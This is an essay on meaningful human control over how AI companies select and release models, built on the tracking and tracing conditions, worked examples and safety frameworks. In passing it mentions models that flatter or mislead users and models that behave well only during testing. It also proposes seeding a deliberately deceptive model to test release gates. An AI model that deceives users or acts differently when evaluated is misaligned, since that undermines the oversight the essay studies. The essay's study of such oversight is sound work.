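An arrangement can fail on either question. Managers may start to worry about flattery, but their worry changes nothing if a script keeps promoting whichever version users rate highest. Or developers may want an honest model but use a test that rewards confident phrasing, so they wouldn't notice if the model became less honest. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, someone who always takes a new job only because it pays more is tracking money, not the rewards of the work. Similarly, a firm that always releases the version with the highest user approval is tracking approval, however sincerely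 its committee talks about honesty.

### A worked example with three models

The following example is invented. A committee has to choose among three finished versions of a model. Trials have given each version a score between 0 and 1 for user approval and another for honesty. The committee adds the approval score to the honesty score multiplied by a weight, w, which expresses how much its members care about honesty:

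total = approval + w × honesty

| Model | Approval | Honesty | Total at w = 0 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.70 | **0.62** | 0.970 | 1.32 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.58 | **1.005** | 1.43 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.000 | **1.45** |

If the committee cares only about approval, it chooses A. If it gives honesty half the weight of approval, it chooses B, and if it weighs them equally, it chooses C. A and B tie when 0.62 + 0.70w = 0.58 + 0.85w, so w is about 0.27, and B and C tie at w = 0.6. The choice therefore tracks the selectors' concern for honesty, but only roughly, since raising w from 0.7 to 0.9 changes nothing when there is no fourth model to choose. Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory lies behind the tracking condition, required only moderate responsiveness to reasons, so this isn't a serious fault.

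The table also shows how accurate the honesty test has to be. At w = 0.5, B beats C by only 0.005, so if B's honesty score were 0.83 instead of 0.85, C would win. A test with errors of that size cannot separate B from C, but the two are nearly equal by the committee's own standards. The test would have to overstate A's honesty by more than 0.07 to put A ahead of both at the same weight.

Now suppose the company adds a commercial floor that bars the sale of any version with an approval score below 0.60. B and C drop out, and A wins whether w is 0, 1 or 100. The same committee still meets, reads the same honesty scores and votes, but it would release A however much its members decided honesty matters. If A's honesty score fell to 0.20, they would notice, and A would still win. The committee has formal control, but its concern for honesty has no effect on which model is released.

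A lower floor of 0.56 would exclude only C, so the committee could still move from A to B if it cared enough about honesty. Constraints like this can limit tracking without preventing it entirely.

Varying the weight is not enough to show whether the committee was tracking honesty, though. A fourth version that scored 0.65 on approval and 0.95 on honesty would win at every w because it beat the others on both scores. We would also have to imagine that version with worse traits. If its honesty score were 0.30 and there were no floor, it would lose to C at w = 1, so the choice does depend on honesty.

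The formula can respond only to what it includes. If testers find that B gives dangerous medical advice, neither of B's scores changes. Similarly, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) favors the tracking condition over rigid moral rules as a basis for guidelines for automated vehicles, because tracking concerns the reasoning behind human decisions and can adapt to the situation. If selectors can set the formula aside when an unforeseen reason comes up, they can track reasons that the formula cannot. But they can also set it aside for bad reasons, so they should have to explain why they did it.

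### What should we hold fixed?

The verdict on the commercial floor depends partly on where the floor came from. Whether a company's need for revenue is a relevant reason is a separate dispute. Either way, we have to decide what to hold fixed when we imagine different selectors or a different model. Fischer and Ravizza advised looking at the mechanism that actually produced the action and at how sensitive and flexible it is. On their view, alternative scenarios only help us find out what that mechanism is disposed to do, and the person doesn't have to be able to bring those scenarios about.

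If the committee set the floor itself and would drop it if a model were dishonest enough, that willingness is part of the mechanism, so the choice tracks strong concerns about honesty but not slight ones. If the finance department set the floor and nobody on the committee can change it, the committee's vote doesn't track honesty at all. We would then have to ask the same questions about the finance department, which may have the substantive control.

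Looking at the actual mechanism also avoids the opposite mistake. Suppose there is no floor, but the law forbids the release of any version with an honesty score below 0.80. The committee sets w at 0.5 and picks B because B is more honest than A. If it had not cared about honesty, it would have preferred A, the law would have ruled A out, and B would still have come into use as the most popular version left. The committee chose B for its honesty, and the law did not have to block A, but a crude test would wrongly show that the committee's concern for honesty made no difference. The commercial floor, by contrast, removed B and C and so determined the result.

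### Testing a real selection process

Nobody can rerun a company's history with different selectors, so the evidence has to come from past decisions and from rehearsals.

The files of rejected candidates are especially useful for checking a selection decision. If a company keeps only the winner's file, an outsider can't tell whether the committee passed over a more popular but less honest version or never saw an alternative. With every candidate's file, the outsider can redo the choice, giving honesty or popularity more weight, and see when the result changes. The files should cover the early rounds, when scripts and engineers eliminate most versions, because a committee that receives only one surviving candidate can refuse it but can't choose a more honest one.

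Changes in a firm's selection criteria also provide evidence of whether its decisions track human reasons. Suppose a firm announces that honesty will count double, and its next five releases are the ones it would have chosen under the old rule. The firm may not have applied the new rule, or the same versions may have been best under both rules. Applying each rule to all the candidates would show which explanation is right.

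To learn whether selectors would notice a bad trait, a company could deliberately build a defective model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did. It could train a version to mislead users, send it through the usual release gate without warning the committee, and stop it before launch if it got through. It should also send through sound versions, because a gate that blocks everything would catch the defective one too. Passing this test would not prove much about subtler defects, or about models that behave well only during testing.

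Written reasons are weaker evidence if people compose them after the decision. In the example with the floor, the committee could truthfully write that it had considered honesty carefully. Reasons written beforehand are harder to adjust to fit the decision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that before an AI agent starts work, its users set out rules, values and conditions for calling in a human. The users then inspect the agent's logs and revise the instructions. The proposal concerns agents in operation, but a release committee could adapt it by writing down, before it sees any scores, which results would make it refuse to release a model.

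Baum and colleagues also sort the failures of such an arrangement into failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A release committee might forget to list honesty among its criteria (specification), or its test might measure something other than what the members meant by honesty (translation). Staff might release a version that the committee had refused (compliance), or nobody might check how the released model behaved (inspection). These failures need different remedies, and a better honesty test would fix only the translation failure.

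We can't tell from a record of approvals alone whether a committee's decisions track human reasons. Suppose a committee has approved forty models. If all forty were sound, a careful committee and one that approves everything would have the same record. We also need an independent estimate of how many candidates had serious defects. If each had a one in ten chance of a serious defect, independently of the others, the probability that all forty were sound is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, so forty approvals would be strong evidence that the committee had approved defective models. If engineers had already removed the defective versions, the approvals would be weak evidence about the committee, and we should examine the engineers' choices instead. Refusals are evidence of tracking only if they fall mostly on defective models, since a committee that tossed a coin would also refuse about half of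 its candidates.

### Published attempts at measurement

Researchers have tried to make the conditions usable in practice, mostly for cars. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate them into four properties that engineers can design for. One property adapts the operational design domain, the car industry's term for the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. They extend the domain to cover what the system morally ought to do as well as what it can do. A release committee could define a model's domain in the same way, for example by allowing translation and excluding medical advice, even if the model can give it.

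Another property is that the humans and the AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The researchers' example is a program that scores recorded job interviews. The employer, the applicants and the program may each have a different representation of "teamwork" or "creativity". Selectors and the designers of a test can likewise mean different things by "honesty".

The other two properties are that people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility, and that explicit links connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. These matter mainly for tracing, but authority without ability also undermines tracking. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the program's recommendations, so the manager's own view of the applicants makes no difference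 to who gets the job.

They regard each property as a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. How much of each is enough depends on the context, and they think determining this generally requires a thorough qualitative study. The properties can therefore help people find weaknesses, but they do not produce a score that a release committee could use as a pass/fail test.

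Empirical work on driving has the same limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Suryana and colleagues applied criteria for tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The study found gaps between what drivers expected of the car and what it did, and that drivers did not consistently follow the rules for its use. The method showed where control failed but did not measure how much control there was, and it would need adapting for each new setting.

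*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that the literature lacks methods for directly evaluating whether drivers and automated cars interact in a way that supports meaningful human control. It combines measurements of behaviour with drivers' reports of their experience and examines how closely the two correspond. The same comparison would be useful for selection decisions. After a long and serious discussion, the committee in the example with the floor would probably report that it had been in control, and only replaying the choice with different weights would show that the discussion had no effect on which model went on sale.

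A driver steers and brakes many times on a single trip, so researchers can collect a lot of data quickly. A release committee may decide only a few times a year, too seldom for reliable statistics. But it keeps files on its decisions, so an auditor can change the honesty scores in a file and ask the same committee to choose again.

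## Whose reasons must selection track, and does profit count?

Suppose the owners of an AI company care only about money. They study sales forecasts closely, release whichever version of a model they expect to earn the most, and would choose a different version if its forecast were better. Their selection decisions respond to their reasons and to the facts that matter to them. If that satisfies the tracking condition, the company wouldn't have to change anything it does to meet a demand for meaningful human control.

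### The unlawful commander

The wording of the 2018 account leaves it open to this objection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that their definition does not specify whose reasons a system should track, except that they must be human. Under it, a system can even disregard its operator, as long as it responds well enough to someone else in the chain, such as a designer, programmer or legislator.

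Their commander, who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, shows how much this allows. The two philosophers argue that even the tracking condition holds in her case, because the weapon responds to her "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" and to the features of the battlefield she wants it to respond to. They have good reason to argue this, since the commander would have an excuse for a deliberate crime if the weapon's failure to distinguish civilians meant that nobody was in control.

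They do not discuss companies that choose between AI models, but the analogy is close. Suppose an executive knows that a model misleads patients about their medicines but releases it to win customers from a rival, and succeeds. The model does not respond to the patients' interests, just as the weapon does not respond to the civilians' interests, and it serves the executive's purpose just as well.

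Yet the same article treats cars differently. On its account, a self-driving car must always obey the traffic rules that society has set through the public authority, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A car that obeyed only a reckless driver would presumably fail the tracking condition, whereas a weapon that obeys only a reckless commander passes, because the relevant person is the public for the car and whoever deploys the machine for the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to make this choice, and that making it means deciding which norms the system should follow, but they give no rule for it. Baum and colleagues identify the same gap and conclude that the substance of meaningful control depends on the answer.

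### Accepting that the owners are in control

One could accept the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally or societally good. On this view, the revenue-driven company is under its owners' control, as cigarette factories were under their makers' control, and critics who dislike what the owners do with it have a complaint about justice.

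This reply keeps the owners answerable, since they cannot blame the market for a model they chose. It also points to remedies other than meaningful human control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, list four ways to close what they call control gaps: meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control and, more speculatively, artificial agents that are moral agents themselves. Someone who thinks the owners have control but use it badly can turn to social control, for instance through law.

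Meaningful human control then becomes a weak requirement. If a government imposed it on model releases, the company described above could comply without changing anything. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp expects more of the concept, noting in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that even if responsibility gaps never occurred, meaningful human control should still ensure that the correct person has the kind of control that responsibility requires. Accepting that the owners have control leaves open whether they are the correct people to have it.

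Maximising revenue is also probably not enough to put a real company's owners in control. Many of them are savers whose pension funds hold the shares, and some would presumably give up a little of their return to avoid misleading patients. If no change in their views could alter a release, the company is tracking revenue rather than their reasons. A founder who reads the test reports and knowingly chooses the money is much more like the commander than a shareholder who has never heard of the model.

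### Reasons that move people and reasons that count in favour

Veluwenkamp denies that a system should track whatever reasons move the people in charge. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On a common view, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

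People can be wrong about their reasons because they mistake the facts, as Alida does about the weather, or because they fail to see that a fact counts for or against something. An executive who releases a flattering model because she thinks flattery is good for users may be wrong about the facts. If she knows flattery will leave them worse off but doesn't see that as a reason against the release, her mistake is normative.

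Veluwenkamp's case for normative reasons starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which underlies the tracking condition. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain why a drug addict with an irresistible craving lacks control. The addict's behaviour follows his motivating reasons perfectly, since he wants the drug, believes that it will give him a high, and takes it. But he cannot act on his reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, he would be in full control. The reasons in an account of meaningful human control that borrows its appeal from Fischer and Ravizza must therefore be normative too.

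This changes the verdict on the revenue-driven company. Expected revenue usually counts in favour of a release because the money pays staff and repays investors to whom the company has made promises, and because sales suggest that customers find the model useful. Profit counts for less where these facts don't hold. Sales that depend on misleading patients, for example, are poor evidence that the patients benefit. Revenue also doesn't reflect harm to people who never buy anything, such as a teacher who has to work out which pupils wrote their own essays. So profit is one relevant reason among others, much as the laws of war allow a commander to seek military advantage but not regardless of the harm to civilians. On this reading, an arrangement that can respond only to profit fails the tracking condition.

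Reason internalists hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on their motivations. If they are right, a sufficiently ruthless owner might have no reason to spare the patients. Veluwenkamp answers that many internalists base reasons on what people would want under idealised conditions, so tracking what they actually want would still be a mistake. His argument won't persuade internalists who accept that a villain may have no reason to be moral, and he concedes that for them it only exposes an assumption of the framework.

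### Does control then mean doing right?

If a system is under meaningful human control only when it follows the reasons that truly count, every wrongful release of a model might seem to be outside human control, and nobody would be to blame for it. The companies that behaved worst would then have the strongest excuse. The same reasoning would excuse a military commander who ordered a wrongful attack.

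We can avoid this problem by asking what an arrangement can respond to, rather than whether it responded correctly this time. As Veluwenkamp summarises Fischer and Ravizza's test, a mechanism must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on some of them in some circumstances. People who pass this test can still do wrong, because they can see a good reason and ignore it. The commander's weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, but she can, and she could have held her fire. The weapon and the commander together could therefore have responded to the civilians' presence, and she is guilty because she disregarded it. This keeps Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict without counting her wrong reasons as the ones to track, though they explain the verdict differently.

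The same distinction applies to companies. Suppose testers at one company report that a model gives wrong doses, and its managers release it anyway to meet a sales target. If they have stopped launches over serious faults before, they were able to respond and chose not to, so they had control and did wrong. At another company, a script publishes whichever version has the best sales forecast, and no test result can stop it. This arrangement fails the tracking condition even if its models turn out to be sound. Its designers are not excused, because they chose the method knowingly, like Fischer and Ravizza's coin-tosser.

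A hard case in between is a company that halts a release only when it expects a fine. Fear of a fine is hardly a moral reason, but the fine exists because legislators had moral reasons to forbid something, and legislators are among the people whose reasons a system may track. The company and the law together respond to those reasons, at least where the law applies and inspectors check compliance. When no law covers a harm, the company again responds to revenue.

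Normative reasons bring a further difficulty, which Veluwenkamp raises himself. Some moral theories, classical utilitarianism among them, hold that all such reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that what is a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. The fact that a model gives wrong doses would then be a reason for the engineer, the chief executive and the regulator alike to keep it off the market. If a release process responds to that fact, we have learned nothing about which of them is responsible for the decision. He sees three options:

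- deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories;
- return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people by definition, and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory;
- stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and leave that to the tracing condition alone.

He finds the last one most plausible, and it suits selection decisions. Whether a company took account of the wrong doses when it released the model is a separate question from who must answer for the release, and the company can get either one right without the other.

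### From this week's launch to the social norm

In 2020, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci arranged the reasons a system might track on a proximity scale, according to how closely each bears on what the system does. Proximal reasons are usually simple and close in time to the action, while distal ones are more general and further away. When a car steers right, the driver's proximal reason may be to leave the motorway. Her increasingly distal reasons may be her plan to get home, her wish to go to bed early, and her aim of doing well at work. Social norms and laws are more distal still, and typically belong to a government or a whole society.

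Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate how a designer could use the scale with a simple policy: the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, John is driving home late and comes upon an accident. He knows he ought to stop but doesn't feel like it, so he accelerates. His car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty of rescue is more distal than his plan to get home. They add that they are not advocating such cars, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

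In a release decision, the most proximal reasons are ones like shipping this version before the end of the quarter. More distal reasons include the company's plan to sell to hospitals, its professed commitment to honesty, and the law on medical products. Someone might reply to the profit objection that selection is meaningfully controlled only if it responds to distal reasons. Then if a manager launched a faulty model to meet a quarterly target and so ruined the plan to sell to hospitals, the launch would not be meaningfully controlled, because the company's own longer-term reasons counted against it and made no difference.

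But distal reasons are not always better. Maximising a company's value over twenty years is about as distal as a business reason can be, and it is still a profit motive. A tester's objection that this version gives wrong doses is as proximal as the launch date. Under the policy of John's car, a company with a settled plan to dominate its market would have to overrule the tester whenever the two conflicted, unless a law or norm were more distal still. Veluwenkamp points out that both normative and motivating reasons can be proximal or distal, and Baum and colleagues also treat the two distinctions as independent. The scale helps to identify the reasons a selection process leaves out, but it can't settle which reasons should prevail.

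### Too vague to use?

Critics can fairly take all this as evidence that meaningful human control is too vague to regulate anything. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who are sympathetic to the requirement, report in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that its content is far from settled "even among those favoring" it. They call it a placeholder and set out to supply the ethical and legal detail.

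Roff and Moyes had defended the openness as deliberate. They described meaningful human control as a space for discussion and negotiation, in which "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs collective definition. This suits diplomats who need common ground before they can bargain. It is less useful to a company that wants to know whether its release process complies, because a company that can supply the missing definition will choose one it already meets.

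Others reply that the two conditions already supply much of the definition. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that they bring the concept a step closer to practice by giving designers high-level requirements. *CARE-Drive* (2026) turns the tracking condition into a behavioural test for vision-language models, which work with images and text and can make decisions for automated cars. These models do not expose the intermediate steps of their decisions, so the test examines whether the decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons.

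This is a good answer to the objection that nobody could check the tracking condition, but not to the objection that the condition permits too much, because an evaluator must choose which reasons to make explicit before testing. An auditor who tested a release committee only against commercial reasons could find the committee highly responsive.

### Which people count?

Scott Robbins lists the questions that the phrase "meaningful human control" obscures, according to *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary of his article by CASSIS at the University of Bonn. They include which humans count in a given application, and whether the designer, operator, subject and government each have the control they need. In decisions about which models to train or deploy, the corresponding people are the staff who build a model, the executives who release it, its users, regulators, and people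 who are affected by the model but don't use it.

Executives' reasons matter because they have duties to investors and employees, but their authority to decide doesn't make all their reasons relevant. An executive's wish to beat a personal rival to market is as idiosyncratic as a driver's private reading of the traffic rules. Engineers and testers are often the first to learn of a fault. If a company takes their measurements but gives them no way to object, it will overlook some of the reasons their knowledge provides when it selects models.

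Collecting users' ratings may not be enough to represent them well. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship with generative AI, reports an argument by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio that formal participation by users is insufficient for meaningful human control if a system admits only the preferences that the model can recognise and systematically shuts out other experiences and values. For example, a thumbs-up button records that a patient liked an answer, but not that the patient put off seeing a doctor because of it. Ratings therefore capture users' motivating reasons but miss some of their normative reasons.

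Regulators speak for people who have no other voice in the company, but mostly about harms that have already prompted a law. People who are affected by a model but don't use it usually have no way to raise their concerns with the company. On the normative reading, their interests count anyway. For example, the interests of a child who will learn from a tutoring model weigh against releasing a bad one, even though nobody expects the child to have a vote. In practice, selectors tend to overlook reasons that nobody brings to them.

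### Letting the public set the threshold

Some researchers want to give affected people a formal part in these decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, often including the public at large. Their model of a deployed system leaves out the company that controls it because, they argue, the company has a special role and ultimately decides what the system will be like. Social choice theorists call a voting rule dictatorial if it always follows one voter, and the researchers suggest that an AI system that ignores public input may be an even more extreme case.

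Their proposal would set the terms of a release decision before development begins. Stakeholders would say what a system must achieve for them to accept it for a particular use, then vote on a small set of measures, using methods that can represent different groups fairly. They would then set binding thresholds, and the researchers suggest doing this with procedures based on the median (middle) proposal.

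A group that exaggerates its demand can shift the median less easily than the average. In an invented example, five groups propose minimum honesty scores for a medical model of 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. The median is 0.80 and the average is 0.79. If the group that wanted 0.60 demands 0.10 instead, the average falls to 0.69 but the median stays at 0.80. In the earlier example with three models and a commercial floor, a threshold of 0.80 would exclude the only version that meets the floor, so the company would have to lower the floor, improve a model or release nothing.

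Once the model is finished, stakeholders might have to decide together whether it has met the thresholds, because test results can be ambiguous. A new use would need its own authorisation. The company could still choose among the versions that pass, but it would no longer set the standard by itself. The researchers believe no one has worked out how to select the measures and their thresholds in a single vote with guarantees of fairness.

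Other schemes stop short of this. Bachmann and colleagues mention the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate about AI, and a method by which the public helps write the principles for training a model. These principles can shape the model's traits, but the company still decides whether to release it. Bachmann and colleagues also discuss the Democracy Levels Framework, which ranks such arrangements from minimal consultation to substantive collective control.

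Voting doesn't settle whose reasons count. The median protects the five groups against exaggeration, but it also gives no extra weight to the group with the most at stake. If the patients proposed 0.95 because they bear the risk, they would still get 0.80 like everyone else. Bachmann and colleagues recognise that equal treatment may be wrong when a system affects people to different degrees, and would let the weights vary. They want people to set the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but someone would have to choose the first council, and the paper leaves open exactly who the stakeholders are.

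A public panel can also end up with only formal control, for instance if the company drafts the list of measures. For deployed systems, the researchers suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the stakeholders' input, and this check would work here too. If the panel's thresholds never exclude a version that the company wanted to release, the company may have been meeting them all along, or it may have steered the panel towards thresholds that would not restrict its choices. Examining the rejected candidates would help to determine which explanation is right.

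Bachmann and colleagues admit that a democratic process does not guarantee good outcomes, but they call it a prerequisite for meaningful control of AI. This requirement is stronger than the 2018 account's, and probably too strong. A company that delays a launch to correct its model's dangerous medical advice has responded to patients' interests even if it never consulted them. But those patients have no way to insist that future managers do the same.

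## Who must understand and answer for a selection decision?

The tracing condition gives patients someone to hold to account when a company stops considering their interests, which the tracking condition doesn't do because it concerns only what a decision responds to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the tracing condition from an idea philosophers use to explain how people can be responsible for harm they could no longer prevent when it happened.

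### The drunk driver and the pilot

A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when he causes a serious accident. We still hold him responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive and that drunk driving can cause accidents. His responsibility traces back to that choice. Tracing can also clear him. If someone had tampered with his brakes or secretly drugged his tea, the accident would trace back to that person.

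A drunk driver is responsible only because he could see, when he chose to drink, roughly what might follow. Without this limit, every failure could be traced to the company's founders, since no model would exist if they had not started the company. An executive who approves a training run usually can't foresee that one of the resulting versions will give wrong doses, but she can foresee that the model will need medical testing before anyone sells it to hospitals. If she approves the run and cuts the testing team, a later failure to notice the wrong doses can be traced partly to her.

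Sometimes responsibility traces back to whoever set up the choice. In a well-known philosophical example, a captain orders Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that the responsibility traces back to the captain. A release committee that receives two faulty versions on the last day before a deadline is in a slightly similar position, and the person who ruled out waiting bears much of the responsibility. But a committee can normally refuse both versions without anyone dying, so its members have a weaker excuse than Jim.

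Van den Hoven's example of the pilot shows what people should do before they rely on a machine. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that steer the plane out of danger in a split second. Pilots normally defer to the system, though they can override it, for example when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden his. Because there is no time to investigate in an emergency, the pilot must check before he enters the cockpit, or have others check for him, whether it will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later keeps him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check.

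The pilot still has to trust the engineers, mechanics and inspectors who worked on the plane. If one of them was careless and he was not, that person is responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can check it without undue difficulty.

An executive who joins a release committee could make the same kind of check. Before her first vote she can ask when the test reports arrive, whether she will see the rejected candidates, and what happens to a launch if she objects. If she never asks, and learns only when a faulty model comes up for release that nobody can stop the launch, she is in the same position as the pilot who skipped the inspection. The people who designed the release process share the responsibility if they made such questions hard to ask.

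### Two requirements on one person

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a weapon to show why one person must meet both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have too little training or experience with it. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse and all the necessary knowledge exists.

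The same thing can happen at an AI company. Suppose evaluators, the staff who test models before release, ask a new model 200 questions about medicines for adults, and it gives a dangerous dose in three answers. The company's threshold is 98 per cent, so the evaluators report a pass at 98.5 per cent and leave the executives to judge whether that is good enough for hospitals. The chief executive accepts that she will answer for the launch, but she thinks 98.5 per cent means the model is nearly perfect and doesn't know that the test left out children. At the same error rate, a million such questions a month from customers would produce about 15,000 dangerous answers.

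The company could teach the chief executive what the evaluators know. A longer report might not be enough, since she could misread that too. Baum and colleagues note that delegation between people depends on a shared understanding that both sides can check. For example, a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. They doubt that AI agents offer a reliable equivalent, but the chief executive could check her understanding with the evaluators by spending an hour asking them what the test left out.

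Alternatively, the company could make the evaluators responsible by giving them the power to stop a launch and telling them they will answer for how they use it. They would then have a reason to mention the missing children. But they may know little about how hospitals will use the model, so they would need to learn about its effects, just as the chief executive needs to learn about its capabilities. If the company made them responsible without giving them the power to stop a launch, they would only be taking the blame for launches they could not prevent.

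Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. Saxon wrote only about generals, but his list adapts easily to what the person responsible for a model release must understand.

| What Saxon's general must consider | A counterpart for an executive releasing a model |
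|---|---|
| The weapon's range, accuracy and power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be nearby | What the model can do that the existing one can't, and who may be exposed to its mistakes |
| Whether it can comply with the laws of war in this particular battlespace | Whether it can stay within the law in this particular use, such as advising patients |
| Whether the mission needs closer human supervision | Which uses need a human to check the answers |
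| Whether staff can deactivate it immediately | Whether the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do once others hold the weights |
| Whether an enemy could tamper with its software | Whether users can get around the safeguards |
| How well its operators are trained | Whether customers know the model's limits |

An executive can answer all of these questions without being able to explain how the model works internally, which even its engineers can't fully do. But she needs to know how far to trust each answer. For example, if nobody has tested the model on questions about children, the correct answer to the second question is that the company doesn't know.

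Saxon thought that even a competent general would struggle to meet these demands, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that an official duty to assess a weapon doesn't guarantee that commanders can do it. They also mention evidence that people who rely on computers to make decisions may feel less responsible for the results. Companies that want to meet the condition would therefore have to train their executives, much as the two philosophers recommend training and licensing drivers of automated cars.

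Because the condition requires a person to be "in a position to understand", a chief executive who leaves a clear report unread still meets it and is responsible for the launch. If the report misled her, she was not in a position to understand, unless she had reason to doubt it. Similarly, if she declined a course on reading test results, her ignorance traces back to that choice, but if the company never offered one, it traces back to the people who put her in the post.

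Someone has to put the findings together before anyone can act on them. In the hospital example, the company as a whole knew both that the test left out children and that the customers would be hospitals, but no one who knew both facts was considering whether to launch. The person who combines the findings doesn't have to understand every technical detail. Hundreds of specialists contribute to a large model, and together they may understand details that none of them understands alone. The pilot also depends on mechanics whose work he couldn't do himself.

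### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets out this rule. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports, assesses the risk that would remain after safeguards, and makes a recommendation. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without its participation. A committee of the board can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

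This structure leaves little doubt about who answers for a release, because the chief executive or the designated person explicitly accepts the remaining risk. It is less certain that this person will understand that risk. The advisory group has the most complete information, but the person it advises controls its membership, so members who want another term may soften their warnings. The board could correct a bad decision, but only if it learned enough in time. As a safeguard, employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An evaluator could then notice that the group had misread a test.

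In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the company did disperse the team, the people who understood the tests best may now be further from the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves to each next stage and oversight by a board committee. It says staff "may" review their determinations with the advisory group, but doesn't require them to.

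The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, came closer to creating a person who meets both requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy, received anonymous reports of violations, and decided with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Someone whose job is to know the policy and the test results, and who shares the decision, has little reason to assume that another department is morally responsible for it.

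Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic publishes its assessment of a model's risks and its reasons for going ahead. Some decisions to go ahead rest partly on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other companies' systems already pose. Those decisions need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This brings in people outside the management, who may be more willing to refuse. But more people must also understand the same evidence, and each may assume that the others have examined it more closely.

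Google DeepMind has relied more on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the plan for dealing with a model that came close to a dangerous capability. A council can meet the tracing condition if at least one member understands the evidence and regards the decision as their own, but it probably doesn't if every member would attribute the decision to the council as a whole.

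These rules all concern severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The advisory group and the council may never consider a trait like flattery, so the decision to accept it may belong to a product manager who isn't named in any framework.

### What the law adds

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see tracing more as a way to ensure that individuals along the chain can prevent an accident, and are motivated to do so, than as a way to find someone to blame afterward. By that standard, a law that makes sure someone understands the model does more than one that only makes someone liable in court.

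OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the entity responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. That company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. But the framework refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and under that document the chief executive decides. The Irish directors may therefore have to answer for a release that somebody else chose. To keep such responsibility from being nominal, companies that sign the Code agree to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

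OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Someone who knows little about a model can sign a declaration that it is safe, but would find it difficult to write down when that declaration would become false. If the hospital model's file had been required to include the sentence "this approval does not cover questions about children", either the evaluators would have told the chief executive about the gap or someone would have noticed that nobody could write the file.

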